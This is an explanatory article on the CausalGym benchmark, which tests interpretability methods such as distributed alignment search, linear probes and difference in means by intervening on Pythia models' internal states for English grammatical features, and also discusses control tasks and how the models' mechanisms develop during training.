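# CausalGym: a benchmark for causal interpretability methods on linguistic tasks

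## How CausalGym tests an interpretability method

CausalGym is a benchmark for interpretability methods, which researchers use to try to work out how a language model arrives at its output. It tests one kind of claim, that a method has found where and in what form a model represents a grammatical feature, such as whether the subject of a sentence is singular or plural. Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024) test such a claim by altering the feature inside the model and checking whether the predicted next word changes to match. Their paper appeared at the August 2024 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, and its scores are for small models of that time.

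Such a check is needed because of a weakness in an older tool, the probing classifier or probe. A researcher runs sentences through a model, records the vectors (lists of numbers) that the model computes along the way, and trains a separate small classifier to predict some property of the sentence from those vectors. High accuracy shows that the vectors contain the information, but not that the model uses it. Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, points out that the model's own predictions play no part in training the probe, so a good probe establishes only a correlation between the vectors and the property.

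In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026) give a clear example of a probe's accuracy failing to predict the effect of deleting the information it finds. They trained small models on strings of nested brackets, where the correct closing bracket depends on which opening bracket is still unmatched. On the harder versions of the task, a probe could recover the nesting depth from the model's vectors with a correlation of about 0.67, but deleting the depth information it had located did not reduce the model's accuracy. Blocking the model's access to the matching opening bracket cut accuracy on distant pairs by about 97 percentage points. Further tests suggested that the depth information does help direct the model's attention, so the model probably did use it.

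### The models and their internal states

The language models that CausalGym covers read a text and assign a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or a piece of a word. They are transformers, which process text in a stack of layers and keep one vector for each token. Each layer reads these vectors and adds its results to them. Researchers call these vectors, across all the layers, the residual stream. A layer can also carry information from an earlier token to a later one through a mechanism called attention. The model computes its next-token probabilities from the vector at the last token alone (*Causal Tongue-Tie*, 2026), so any information it needs from earlier tokens has to reach that vector. To predict *is* after *The author near the senators*, for example, the model has to carry the information that the subject is singular from *author* to *senators* before the final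 layer.

CausalGym also adopts the linear representation hypothesis, under which vectors encode a concept in a linear subspace, in the simplest case a single direction. A feature with two values, such as grammatical number (singular or plural), would then need only one direction, and moving a vector along it would change the noun's number and nothing else about the noun.

Arora and colleagues tested nine sizes of model from Pythia, a series that Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2023) built for this kind of research. The nine range from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), and the two smallest are later additions to the series. All Pythia models were trained on the same, mostly English, text in the same order, so a difference between a small and a large model does not come from different data. For each model in the original release, which ran from 70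 million to 12 billion parameters, Biderman and colleagues also published 154 checkpoints, copies saved at successive points in training, which let researchers see when a mechanism forms.

### From SyntaxGym to templates

The sentences in CausalGym derive from SyntaxGym, a collection of grammar tests for language models whose contents Hu, Gauthier and colleagues (2020), in *A Systematic Assessment of Syntactic Generalization in Neural Language Models*, describe. A SyntaxGym test suite typically has 20 to 30 items. Each item is one sentence in several versions, or conditions, and all versions divide into the same regions, such as the subject, the preposition and the main verb. One suite on subject–verb agreement has four conditions per item (an asterisk marks an ungrammatical sentence):

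- The author near the senators is good.
- *The author near the senators are good.
- *The authors near the senator is good.
- The authors near the senator are good.

A model passes this item if it assigns a higher probability to *is* than to *are* after *author*, and the reverse after *authors*. The noun after *near* is a distractor that always has the opposite number to the subject, so a model that matched the verb to the nearest noun would fail.

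This is a test of behaviour, and two things stood in the way of using it to study mechanisms. The first is the ungrammatical sentences. *The author near the senators is* and *The author near the senators are* share every word up to the verb, so a model reading from left to right has computed exactly the same vectors for both when it comes to predict the verb. Copying a vector from one to the other would change nothing. What the experiment needs is a minimal pair of a different sort: two sentences that are both grammatical, that differ in one feature, and that therefore call for different next words. Arora and colleagues keep the two grammatical conditions, cut each off before the verb, and make the verb the expected answer. They also hold the distractor constant, which SyntaxGym does not:

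- The **author** near the senators → *is*
- The **authors** near the senators → *are*

The same requirement ruled out *BLiMP* (Warstadt, Parrish and colleagues, 2019), a much larger resource with 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs each. Every pair contrasts an acceptable sentence with an unacceptable one, such as *The cats annoy Tim* and *The cats annoys Tim*.

The second obstacle was that SyntaxGym's suites have fewer than 50 items, too few to train a method and then test it on new sentences. Because all items in a suite share the same sequence of regions, Arora and colleagues could treat each region as a slot and fill it with material from any item. For example, a suite with ten subjects, five prepositions and ten distractors (invented figures) would yield 500 different pairs. The researchers manually removed fillers that would have produced doubtful sentences. To generate a pair, their program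 first picks two different types, here singular and plural. It then draws a subject and a next word of the matching type for each sentence, and fills every remaining slot with the same choice in both.

CausalGym has 29 tasks in five families. Arora and colleagues started with the 33 suites in SyntaxGym's original release, dropped two on center embedding (clauses nested inside one another), which did not give grammatical pairs, and merged six on reflexive pronouns into three. They also added one new task on the gender of pronouns.

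| Family | Tasks | Example pair and expected next words |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement | 4 | John / Jane walked because → he / she |
| Licensing | 7 | No / The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has shown → any / some |
| Garden path effects | 6 | While the students dressed, / dressed the comedian → was / for |
| Gross syntactic state | 4 | While the / The lawyers lost the plans → they / . |
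| Long-distance dependencies | 8 | I know that / what the uncle grabbed → him / . |

In the licensing example, *any* needs a negative word earlier in the sentence. A garden path sentence has an opening that is easy to misread. Without the comma, the comedian seems to be the person the students dressed. The comma makes the comedian the subject of a new clause, so a verb should follow. Gross syntactic state concerns larger units. *While* opens a subordinate clause, so a main clause must follow *plans*. In the last example, *what* already stands for the thing grabbed, so *him* cannot also be the object.

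The models' average accuracy on these tasks rises from 62% for the smallest to 89% for the largest, compared with 50% for guessing. If a model cannot do a task, it may have no working mechanism for a method to find.

For each task, Arora and colleagues draw 200 training pairs and add each pair again with its two sentences swapped, which gives 400 examples with perfectly balanced answers. They build the test set the same way from 50 more pairs, which gives 100 examples, and the program redraws any sentence that already occurs in the training set. The public dataset, which aryaman posted on Hugging Face as *causalgym*, has 11,600 training rows and 2,900 rows each for validation and testing, or 400, 100 and 100 per task.

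### Changing the state

Each test runs the model on two sentences, a base and a source. The base is the sentence on which the experimenter wants to change the model's answer, such as *The author near the senators*. The source is then *The authors near the senators*. The experimenter chooses a site, meaning one region at one layer, runs the model on the source, and saves the residual-stream vector at that site. The experimenter then runs the model on the base, replaces some or all of the vector at the site with the corresponding part of the source vector, and lets the later layers compute from the altered vector. If the model now gives *are* a higher probability than *is*, changing that one site was enough to make it continue as though the subject were plural.

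A region can be several tokens long, and the base and source can have different numbers of tokens. Arora and colleagues therefore intervene at the last token of the region in each sentence. However, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) found in *Whose Effect Is It?* that the released code reads a different token for some or all training pairs on 19 of the 29 tasks.

The least selective form of the intervention is whole-state patching, which CausalGym calls the vanilla intervention. It replaces the entire base vector **b** with the source vector **s**. If the model's answer shifts, something at the site matters for the choice of verb, but the test does not show which part of the vector is responsible because the whole vector was replaced.

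The methods under test make a narrower claim. Each proposes one direction **a** for a given task and site, and the claim is that the feature lies along it. To test this, the one-direction interchange gives the base the source's value along **a** and leaves the rest of the base vector in place:

new vector = **b** + ((**s** − **b**) · **a**) **a**

The dot denotes the dot product, which multiplies two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. When **a** has length one, (**s** − **b**) · **a** is the distance from base to source along **a**, and the formula moves the base vector by that distance in that direction. The vector **a** must have length one because doubling its length would move the base four times as far.

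For example, let the base vector be **b** = (2, 1), the source vector be **s** = (0, 3) and the direction be **a** = (0.6, 0.8), which has length one because 0.36 + 0.64 = 1. The difference **s** − **b** is (−2, 2). Its dot product with **a** is −1.2 + 1.6 = 0.4, and 0.4 times **a** is (0.24, 0.32). Adding this to **b** gives the new vector, (2.24, 1.32). The component along **a** rises from 2.0 to 2.4, matching the source, while the component at right angles to **a** is unchanged. Patching the whole state would have produced (0, 3), a much larger change.

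The restriction is far more severe in a real model. The vectors of the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model have 4,096 entries, so the interchange changes the state along only one of 4,096 independent directions. Reversing the sign of **a** does not change the result, so a method only has to identify the line along which singular and plural differ. The source sentence determines which way to move along it. The same **a** also has to work for all 100 test examples, half of which change singular to plural and half plural to singular. Arora and colleagues compare seven ways of choosing **a**, including the probe, whose weights already form such a direction, and a learning method called distributed alignment search.

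### Scoring the effect

To measure how far an intervention moves the model's answer, CausalGym uses the log odds-ratio. The odds compare the probabilities of the two expected words, and the score combines the odds before and after the intervention:

log odds-ratio = log [ (base word ÷ source word, before) × (source word ÷ base word, after) ]

Suppose the model gives *is* a probability of 0.6 and *are* 0.1 before the intervention, and *is* 0.2 and *are* 0.4 after it. The ratio of *is* to *are* before the intervention is 6, and the ratio of *are* to *is* afterward is 2. The product of these ratios is 12, and the score is its natural logarithm, about 2.48. A score of zero means the odds have not moved, and a negative score means they have moved the wrong way, toward *is*.

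An intervention can score high even if the original word remains more likely. In the example, the two words become equally likely at a score of log 6, about 1.79, and above that *are* is more likely. If the initial odds in favor of *is* had been higher, the same score of 2.48 might have left *is* more likely. The score also ignores the rest of the vocabulary. Final probabilities of 0.02 for *is* and 0.04 for *are* would also give 2.48, even though other words would have 94% of the probability. The score has no upper limit, so it can keep rising long after *are* has become the more likely word.

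Averaging over the 100 test examples gives one score for each site. A template with five regions has eighty sites in a model with sixteen layers. Arora and colleagues calculate a method's overall score by taking the highest score in each layer and averaging these over all the layers. For example, suppose a model has two layers, and a method scores 3.0 at the subject and 0.2 at the last word in the first layer, and 0.5 and 2.0 in the second. Its overall score would be (3.0 + 2.0) ÷ 2 = 2.5.

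CausalGym requires an effect in every layer because each layer receives only what the previous one left in the residual stream. If the subject's number were missing from every token's vector at layer 8, no later layer could recover it, and it could not influence the verb. A feature that affects the output must therefore be present somewhere in each layer, though its location may shift from the subject in early layers to the last word in late ones. Taking the best region allows for that shift, and averaging over layers penalises a method that finds the feature only where it is easy to find.

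That argument guarantees that the information is somewhere in the layer, but not that it is in a single region, as the score assumes. If the information is spread over several tokens, no single region shows the full effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz describe a simple example outside CausalGym, in which two versions of a movie review differ in an adjective and a verb. Copying the vector of either word alone at an early layer moved the model's answer about half as far as copying the whole layer. The residual stream also doesn't guarantee that one direction is enough, so Arora and colleagues rely on the linear representation hypothesis and on the choice of two-valued features. The best region is also selected on the same test examples used to report the score, which biases the score slightly upward through chance.

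### Limits of the design

All the tasks are in English, and Arora and colleagues expect that results might differ substantially in other languages. The tasks also all concern grammar, so a method's rank is weak evidence of how well it would work on factual knowledge, sentiment or other behaviour. The scores published in 2024 cover only Pythia models, which were all trained on the same data in the same order, and different data might have produced different mechanisms. Tanyel and Ayvaz have since run the 29 tasks on GPT-2, SmolLM2 and Qwen2.5 models.

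The restriction to one direction also makes a low score ambiguous. The method may have chosen the wrong direction, or no single direction at that site may have been enough. Each feature in CausalGym has exactly two values, and a feature with more, such as grammatical person, may well need several directions. Arora and colleagues did not rank methods that look for larger subspaces or non-linear encodings.

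## Seven methods compared, with and without a control task

Arora and colleagues compare seven methods, which differ in what they use to choose the direction **a**. Distributed alignment search (DAS) uses the model's output. The others use at most the residual-stream vectors at the site and the class of each sentence, such as singular or plural.

### How each method chooses its direction

In the table, **x** is the vector at the site for one training sentence, **x̄** is the average of all these vectors, and **μ**₁ and **μ**₂ are the averages for the two classes.

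| Method | Direction **a** | What it uses |
|---|---|---|
| DAS | minimises −∑ log *p*(source's next word after the interchange along **a**) | the model's output |
| Linear probe | the weights in *p*(class 1) = σ(**a** · **x** + *c*) | vectors and classes |
| Difference in means | **μ**₁ − **μ**₂ | vectors and classes |
| Linear discriminant analysis (LDA) | **Σ**⁻¹(**μ**₁ − **μ**₂) | vectors and classes |
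| Principal component analysis (PCA) | maximises ∑ ((**x** − **x̄**) · **a**)² | vectors |
| *k*-means | **m**₁ − **m**₂, the centres of two clusters | vectors |
| Random baseline | a random vector | nothing |

The difference in means is the average vector of the singular sentences minus the average vector of the plural ones. LDA multiplies this difference by the inverse of the covariance matrix **Σ**, which describes how much the vectors vary within a class and in which directions. This shrinks the difference along directions in which sentences of the same class vary widely. If both classes follow normal distributions with the same covariance, no other direction separates them better. Training a linear probe adjusts its weights **a** and a constant *c* until the function σ, which turns any number into a probability, predicts the classes well.

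PCA and *k*-means do not use the class labels. PCA takes the direction along which the vectors vary most, and *k*-means sorts the vectors into two clusters and takes the direction from one centre to the other. Both can find the feature only if it accounts for much of the variation at the site.

DAS begins with a random direction, **a**. For each training pair, it performs the interchange along **a**, measures the probability the model then gives to the source's next word, and adjusts **a** to raise that probability. The model's weights stay frozen. Arora and colleagues make one pass through the 400 training examples in batches of four, which gives 100 adjustments. They use a learning rate (the size of each adjustment) five times the one in earlier work. On the smallest model, DAS ended with a score of 1.63 at the lower rate and 3.91 at the higher one.

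DAS and the probe are usually both classed as supervised because they need labelled examples. Tanyel and Ayvaz separate them because the probe is trained without using the intervention's effect. DAS is trained on an objective very close to CausalGym's own measure, because raising the probability of the source's next word also raises the log odds-ratio.

### The published scores

These 2024 scores are averaged over all 29 tasks. The token error in the released code affects 19 of those tasks and lowered the scores of the probe and the difference in means.

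| Method | 14M | 1B | 6.9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 10.74 | 9.95 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 3.66 | 3.42 |
| Difference in means | 1.04 | 3.17 | 2.91 |
| *k*-means | 0.50 | 2.13 | 1.87 |
| PCA | 0.48 | 2.07 | 1.81 |
| LDA | 0.11 | 0.29 | 0.27 |
| Random | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

The scores are natural logarithms, so the gaps between them are larger than they look. In the 6.9-billion-parameter model, DAS scores 9.95, which means it typically multiplies the odds in favour of the source's next word by about 21,000. The probe scores 3.42, a factor of about 31.

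DAS's lead depends heavily on the task. In the same model, DAS averages 5.04 on the four agreement tasks and the probe averages 4.58, but on the six garden path tasks DAS averages 12.54 and the probe 1.97. The probe scores higher on one task, subject–verb agreement across an object relative clause (*The guard / guards that the customers hated* → *is / are*), by 6.16 to 5.82. On the task with *While the / The lawyers lost the plans*, DAS scores 18.25 and the probe 2.52. The code error affects both of these tasks. When Tanyel and Ayvaz re-ran the corrected code on models of up to 410 million parameters, DAS came first on every affected task.

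DAS can also score highly on tasks where the model does poorly. One garden path task contrasts *The infant who was brought the sandwich from the kitchen with a new microwave*, which calls for *by*, with the same sentence without *who was*, which calls for a full stop. The 6.9-billion-parameter model gets this right only 57% of the time, yet DAS scores 16.65, its fourth-highest result on the 29 tasks. A score this high is hard to read as a measure of how well the model handles the construction, though low accuracy does not prove that the model lacks a mechanism for it, since the odds can move in the right direction without changing which word the model prefers.

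PCA doesn't use labels, and its results suggest that this works when the feature being sought accounts for most of the variation. On the three subject–verb agreement tasks, PCA scores about 0.3 in the largest model, because the subject can be any of several nouns and the differences between them probably outweigh the difference between singular and plural. On the two tasks that test *ever* against *never*, it scores 5.99 and 6.55, close to the scores for difference in means. In those tasks the first word is always *No* or *The*, so the feature accounts for most of the variation at that word.

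The probe's lead over the difference in means may not be real, because almost all of it comes from tasks affected by the code error. On the ten unaffected tasks, the probe averages 4.12 and the difference in means 4.11 in the largest model, while DAS averages 10.62.

### Replacing the answers with arbitrary words

DAS trains on nearly the same quantity that CausalGym measures, so it might score well by finding a direction that produces the required word, whether or not the model normally uses that direction. Research on probes faced a similar problem, because a flexible classifier can memorise its training labels. In 2019 John Hewitt and Percy Liang proposed control tasks, in which researchers train the probe on arbitrary labels that it can only memorise. If the probe does almost as well on these as on the real labels, its accuracy on the real labels is weak evidence about what the model's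 vectors encode.

In *Interpretability at Scale*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2023) found that a variant of DAS could also fit arbitrary answers. They were studying how Alpaca, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions, determines whether a price lies within a given range. As a check, they applied the method to a model with the same design but random weights, which could not do the task. The method found a representation that shifted probability to the words *yes* and *no*, but did not distinguish when each was correct. The method could also shift probability to *dog* and *give*. The representation scored 0% on every robustness check, including new price ranges and irrelevant added text, and 0% again in a second random model. They concluded that the structure had arisen by chance and that very large models might be more prone to such accidents.

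Arora and colleagues ran a control task on trained models. They kept every sentence and its class but replaced the expected next words. In the task on the gender of pronouns, for example, *dog* replaces *he* and *give* replaces *she*. They could not copy Hewitt and Liang's design exactly with CausalGym's tasks. The model may still represent the difference between *John* and *Jane*, and only the link from that difference to the next word is arbitrary.

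A method's selectivity is its log odds-ratio on the real task minus its log odds-ratio on the control task. Arora and colleagues subtract at each site, then combine the sites as they do for the ordinary score.

| Model size | DAS | Linear probe | Difference in means |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14M | 1.84 | 1.38 | 1.24 |
| 70M | 2.87 | 2.86 | 2.15 |
| 160M | 2.93 | 3.27 | 2.34 |
| 1B | 3.34 | 4.24 | 3.09 |
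| 6.9B | 2.48 | 3.79 | 2.85 |

The probe overtakes DAS at 160 million parameters and stays ahead at every larger size. The difference in means overtakes it at 1.4 billion.

In the largest model, DAS falls from 9.95 to 2.48, so its control score must average at least 7.47 at the regions where it does best on the real tasks. This means it typically shifts the odds between *dog* and *give* by a factor of more than 1,700. In one of the tasks without the code error (*No / The consultant that has helped the taxi driver has* → *ever / never*), DAS scores 14.01 but its selectivity is only 0.73. Arora and colleagues conclude that much of DAS's advantage comes from its access to the model's output during training.

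DAS still leads the probe in two families. In the largest model, on gross syntactic state, DAS has an average selectivity of 4.15 and the probe 1.33. On garden path effects, DAS has 2.46 and the probe 1.50. The probe leads in the other three families.

### Are the control words neutral?

Some selectivity figures are higher than the scores they are computed from. One task uses cleft sentences such as *What the young man did / ate was*, where the expected next word is *make* with *did* and *for* with *ate*. In the largest model, the probe has a score of 4.53 and a selectivity of 10.39 on this task. Selectivity is the score minus the control score, so it can exceed the score only if the control score is negative at some sites, where the interchange moved the odds between *dog* and *give* in the wrong direction. Whole-state patching, which involves no training, shows the same pattern, with a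 score of 5.81 and a selectivity of 12.71. The code error affects this task, but the probe's selectivity also exceeds its score on all four tasks with *any* or *ever*, which the error does not affect.

A likely explanation is that a noun and a verb are not neutral answers in a test of grammar. *What the young man did was* calls for a verb, so *give* fits there, as *make* does, but not after *What the young man ate was*. If the control task pairs *did* with *dog*, the model's knowledge of grammar works against the control answers and makes the score negative. The opposite pairing would make it positive. Agreement tasks have a similar problem, since *give* agrees with a plural subject but not a singular one.

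The control task also measures something different for DAS than for the other methods. DAS is retrained on the new words and can find a new direction. For the probe or the difference in means, the new words change neither the vectors nor the classes, so the direction stays the same. Their control score only measures how the original interchange affects *dog* and *give*, and swapping the two words would reverse its sign at every site. These methods never use the output, so the score cannot show that they have been fitted to it.

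The control task is therefore informative mainly about DAS. DAS is still less selective than the probe when the two cleft tasks are excluded. In the largest model, average selectivity is then 2.51 for DAS and 3.31 for the probe. DAS's selectivity is also below the probe's unadjusted score of 3.42.

### Why the best classifier can be a poor intervention

LDA uses the same class averages as the difference in means, but in the largest model it scores 0.27, while the difference in means scores 2.91. To see how this can happen, suppose the vectors have two entries and the class averages differ by (2, 1). Within each class, the first entry has a variance of 100 and the second a variance of 1. LDA divides each part of the difference by its variance, which gives (0.02, 1), a direction almost entirely along the second entry. This direction suits classification because the first entry varies too much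 within each class to distinguish the classes reliably.

LDA's direction can be a bad choice for an interchange. The two classes differ by (2, 1) on average. An interchange along the difference in means carries over all of this, while one along LDA's direction carries over only about (0.02, 1.04). If the later layers read the subject's number mainly from the first entry, LDA's intervention will have almost no effect.

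A shortage of data also hurts LDA. With 4,096 entries per vector and only 400 training sentences, the estimated covariance matrix has no inverse, so the LDA formula cannot be applied directly. In the smallest model, vectors have only 128 entries, yet LDA still scores just 0.11, against 1.04 for the difference in means. If the matrix is invertible there, the shortage of data cannot fully explain LDA's poor results.

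Arora and colleagues found that probes had more effect with L2 regularisation, a penalty on the sum of the squared weights. In the 70-million-parameter model, whose vectors have 512 entries, the best penalty raised the score from 1.72 to 2.70. The best penalty strength grew with the size of the vectors, from 10 to 100 to 1,000 across the three smallest models. For the largest model, they tried strengths of one million and ten million. They left the reason as an open question.

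Part of the answer is that strengthening the probe's L2 penalty eventually turns its weights toward the difference in means. A very strong penalty keeps the weights close to zero, so the probe gives every sentence a probability of about one half. Each class 1 sentence then pulls the weights toward its own vector, and each class 2 sentence pushes them away from its vector with equal force. When the classes are the same size, these effects add up to a vector proportional to **μ**₁ − **μ**₂.

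The published scores mostly fit this account. In the largest model, raising the penalty from one million to ten million lowers the probe's average from 3.42 to 3.08, closer to the difference in means at 2.91. The task with *While the lawyers* is one exception, since the probe falls from 2.52 to 2.16 although the difference in means scores 3.50. L1 regularisation, which penalises the absolute size of the weights and drives many of them to zero, does not lead to the difference in means. In the 31-million-parameter model, strengthening that penalty from 1 to 1,000 cut the score from 0.83 to 0.11, so small weights alone are evidently not what helps.

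Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, provide more direct evidence that classifying and intervening call for different directions. They studied a family of directions given by

**w** = (**Σ** + λ**I**)⁻¹(**μ**₁ − **μ**₂)

where **I** is the identity matrix and they scale **w** to length one. When **Σ** has an inverse, setting λ to zero gives LDA, and as λ grows the direction approaches the difference in means. They tested the family on truthfulness and sentiment in three instruction-tuned models of 8 to 12 billion parameters. In all six combinations, the direction that changed the model's behaviour most lay closer to the difference in means than the direction that classified best. For truthfulness, the best classifier had only 21–64% of the effect of the difference in means.

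Sadeghi and Becker used steering, which adds a direction to the model's state at a strength the experimenter chooses. The difference in means is a common steering vector, but CausalGym uses it in interchanges, where a source sentence, rather than the experimenter, determines how far the base moves. To make the comparison fair, Sadeghi and Becker adjusted the strength of each direction until all had the same side effect on unrelated text.

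They explain most of their result by the angle between each direction and the difference in means. If the model responds only to the part of a push that lies along the difference in means, most of a push along a direction at a wide angle to it has no effect. At the classifier end of their family, the cosine of this angle was between 0.25 and 0.46. The same reasoning suggests an even greater loss for an interchange, because the angle reduces both how far the base moves and how much of that movement lies along the difference in means. The effect would then scale with the square of the cosine, so cosines of 0.25 and 0.46 would leave about 6% and 21% of it.

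This supports the explanation for LDA's failure and for the benefit of L2 regularisation, but it does not settle Arora and colleagues' question. Sadeghi and Becker calculated their directions from a formula instead of training logistic probes, and they did not test interchanges or grammatical features. Their results for sentiment were also less clear. In the main experiment, the best classifier steered about as well as the difference in means, and directions between the two did 27–56% better. When they used the same texts for classifying and steering, that gain disappeared in two of the three models and shrank in the third.

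## How two grammatical mechanisms form during training

Biderman and colleagues saved Pythia at many points in its training, so researchers can apply CausalGym's tests to the model at different stages of learning. Arora and colleagues did this for two rules of English in the 1-billion-parameter model, using DAS, the highest-scoring of the seven methods they tested.

The first rule concerns negative polarity items, words such as *any* and *ever* that need a negative word or something similar earlier in the sentence:

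- **No** athlete that loved the ministers has landed → *any*
- **The** athlete that loved the ministers has landed → *some*

The rule excludes *any* from the second sentence. To apply it, the model has to carry information from the first word past a relative clause.

The second rule concerns filler–gap dependencies, in which a word such as *who* appears early in a clause and leaves an empty place later on:

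- My friend reported **that** the uncle forged the painting with the help of → *him*
- My friend reported **who** the uncle forged the painting with the help of → *.*

In the second sentence, *who* (the filler) stands for the person who helped, so the position after *of* must stay empty (the gap). If *that* replaces *who*, *of* still needs an object. The fully trained model gives the correct continuation a higher probability than the incorrect one on 97% of the negative polarity examples and 89% of the filler–gap examples. The token error in the released code affects neither task.

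### Reading a map of scores

For each task, Arora and colleagues drew a grid with one row for each region of the sentence and one column for each of the model's sixteen layers. DAS learns a separate direction for every cell, and the cell's shade shows the average log odds-ratio for an intervention at that region and layer. A dark cell means that changing the vector there along its direction moves the model's answer far toward the source's next word.

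A transformer's design determines part of the pattern. Attention carries information only from earlier tokens to later ones, so words before the differing word, such as *My friend reported*, can have no effect. After the last layer, the model uses only the final token's vector, so only the final region can be dark in the last column. A mechanism therefore appears as a trail of dark cells from the differing word in the early layers to the final word in the late ones, and the informative part of the map is the regions between those two words.

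### The finished mechanisms

Arora and colleagues interpret their results for negative polarity as showing that the fully trained model moves the negation feature from *No* to *that* in an early layer, then to the auxiliary *has* in the middle layers, and finally to the main verb, *landed*, where the model uses it to predict *any*. They describe the filler–gap mechanism as similarly complex.

Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the negative polarity map, training DAS from three random starting directions instead of the original one. Their map closely matched the published one, with a rank correlation of 0.99. They also made a second map by whole-state patching, which involves no training. Patching had its largest effect at *No* in layers 0 to 3, at *that* in layer 4, at *has* in layers 5 to 8 and at the main verb from layer 9 onward. The path that Arora and colleagues described therefore does not depend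 on DAS.

The best region in the DAS map stays at *No* until layer 8, although the effect of whole-state patching has by then moved to *that* and *has*. From layer 6, changing the vector at *No* along the DAS direction moved the answer by 1.1 to 1.4 times the total effect (the shift in log odds from replacing the whole input). Copying the entire vector at *No* in the same layers gave at most 0.06 times the total effect, even in combination with another region. When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the model's attention weights at their values in the unaltered base run, at least 97% of this DAS effect disappeared. The DAS change at *No* evidently works by changing later tokens' attention weights, which the ordinary difference between *No* and *The* hardly affects at that depth.

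The published map has the same dark row, running into the late layers, and Arora and colleagues do not discuss it. A reader who took every dark cell as a step in the mechanism would wrongly conclude that the model still relies on the vector at *No* halfway through its layers. By that point, the model has almost stopped using it.

### The order in which the regions appear

Arora and colleagues ran the same experiments on earlier checkpoints to see how these paths form. Most of the changes they describe happen in the first 3,000 of 143,000 training steps.

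| Training step | Negative polarity | Filler–gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | effect at *No / The*, in every layer but the last, and at the main verb | – |
| 2,000 | the auxiliary joins in the middle layers, and the effect at *No / The* shrinks back to the early layers | effect at *that / who*, at the following *the* and at the final word |
| 3,000 | *that* joins | – |
| after 10,000 | – | the main verb, *forged*, joins |

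Arora and colleagues write that the effect first emerges "at the NPI" at step 1,000, but they must mean the row for *No / The*. The negative polarity item (NPI) is *any*, which the model predicts and which is not part of its input, so it has no row on the map. The *No / The* row also fits their summary, in which the model first moves information directly from the word that differs to the output position and adds intermediate steps later.

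The summary fits negative polarity better than the filler–gap task. The first stage CausalGym reports for the filler–gap mechanism is step 2,000, and by then the map already includes an intermediate word, the *the* after *who*. The reported checkpoints do not establish that a direct route came first.

The rebuilt map also raises a doubt about the negative polarity result at step 1,000, where DAS finds an effect at *No / The* in every layer but the last. That is the most layers an early word's effect could span, since nothing reads its vector after the final layer. The effect could be genuine, because if the model had not yet learned to use the intermediate words, later layers would have to get the information from *No* itself. But DAS also produces a long dark row at *No* in the finished model, where whole-state patching shows that most of the row does not reflect what the model normally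 does. The same patching at step 1,000 could separate the two explanations, but Tanyel and Ayvaz rebuilt the map only for the finished model.

### Stages or gradual growth

Arora and colleagues conclude that the model learns both mechanisms "in discrete stages, not gradually". Their evidence for the order of events is better than their evidence that the changes were sudden. After step 1,000, Pythia's public checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart. The auxiliary has little effect at one of them and a clear effect at the next, but its effect could have grown steadily in between. The main verb joined the filler–gap mechanism sometime in the 133,000 steps after step 10,000, which leaves even more room for gradual growth.

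Arora and colleagues also identified the stages by looking at the maps, without a numerical threshold for when a region counts as part of the mechanism. They note that the negative polarity effect is spread over several regions in the intermediate layers, so deciding which regions to count is partly a matter of judgement. The result comes from a single training run of one model.

DAS finds an effect at every checkpoint tested, even the one from before training, when the model's weights were random. A random network still passes some of the difference between *No* and *The* on to later vectors, and DAS can search for a direction that turns this difference into a shift toward the required word. Wu and colleagues had also found effects in untrained models with their variant of DAS. A dark cell at an early checkpoint is therefore weak evidence of a mechanism unless it is much darker than the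 same cell in the untrained model. Even in the finished model, much of the DAS score depends on the method's ability to produce arbitrary answers. DAS scores 10.51 on the negative polarity task, with a selectivity of 3.32, and 11.82 on the filler–gap task, with a selectivity of 3.51.

The linear probe never uses the model's output, so it gives some independent support for the pattern DAS found. Arora and colleagues found that the two methods largely agree on which regions have the greatest effect in each layer, although the effects DAS finds are larger. In the finished model, the probe scores 4.33 and 6.23 on the two tasks, close to the 4.41 and 6.22 from whole-state patching. The whole pattern is therefore unlikely to be an artifact of DAS. This is weaker evidence about timing, because two methods can agree on where an effect is at each checkpoint without showing how it changed between checkpoints.

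The closest independent test of the training result uses no learned directions. In *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, Kumon and Yanaka (2026) applied whole-state patching to the same Pythia model at steps 1,000, 2,000, 3,000, 4,000, 10,000 and 143,000. They compared two filler–gap constructions:

- an embedded question, *The man knows who / that the teacher liked* → *.* / *her*
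- a pseudo-cleft, *Who / That the dancer is listening to* → *is* / *you*

The scores for both constructions rose at every checkpoint, and rose faster in the early layers than in the late ones. The embedded question's scores had roughly reached their final values by step 4,000, while the pseudo-cleft's scores were still below theirs at step 10,000. Kumon and Yanaka attribute this difference in speed to frequency. Embedded questions are about 15 times as common as pseudo-clefts in a collection of annotated English text.

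Their result supports an early start followed by a long period of further change. It fits gradual growth at least as well as discrete stages, but it doesn't rule stages out, because six checkpoints are too few to show the shape of a curve and a score can keep rising while new regions join one at a time. Their sentences are also much shorter than the one about the forged painting, so they have fewer places for an intermediate step.

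Kumon and Yanaka studied negative polarity only in fully trained models, and found no mechanism common to the eight constructions they tested, which included conditionals, questions and sentences with *only*. The path from *No* through *that* and *has* may therefore be specific to sentences of this form. Across seven filler–gap constructions, by contrast, the model relied on the same few attention heads, the units within a layer that each move information between tokens.

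### Do filler–gap sentences share a mechanism?

CausalGym trains and tests each direction on sentences from one template, so a direction that works there might reflect details of the template more than filler–gap dependencies in general. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025) tested this in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions* by training a direction on one kind of sentence and using it on another. Their seven constructions included embedded questions, relative clauses, clefts (*It was the boy that the man liked*) and topicalization (*Actually, the boy the man liked*), which moves an object to the front for emphasis.

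CausalGym used one-direction DAS on the 1.4-billion-parameter Pythia model, with 200 sentences and their minimal pairs to train the direction and 400 sentences to test it. At each word, it took the highest log odds-ratio in any layer and divided it by the score on the constructions the direction had been trained on. The experiment gave similar results on the 2.8- and 6.9-billion-parameter models.

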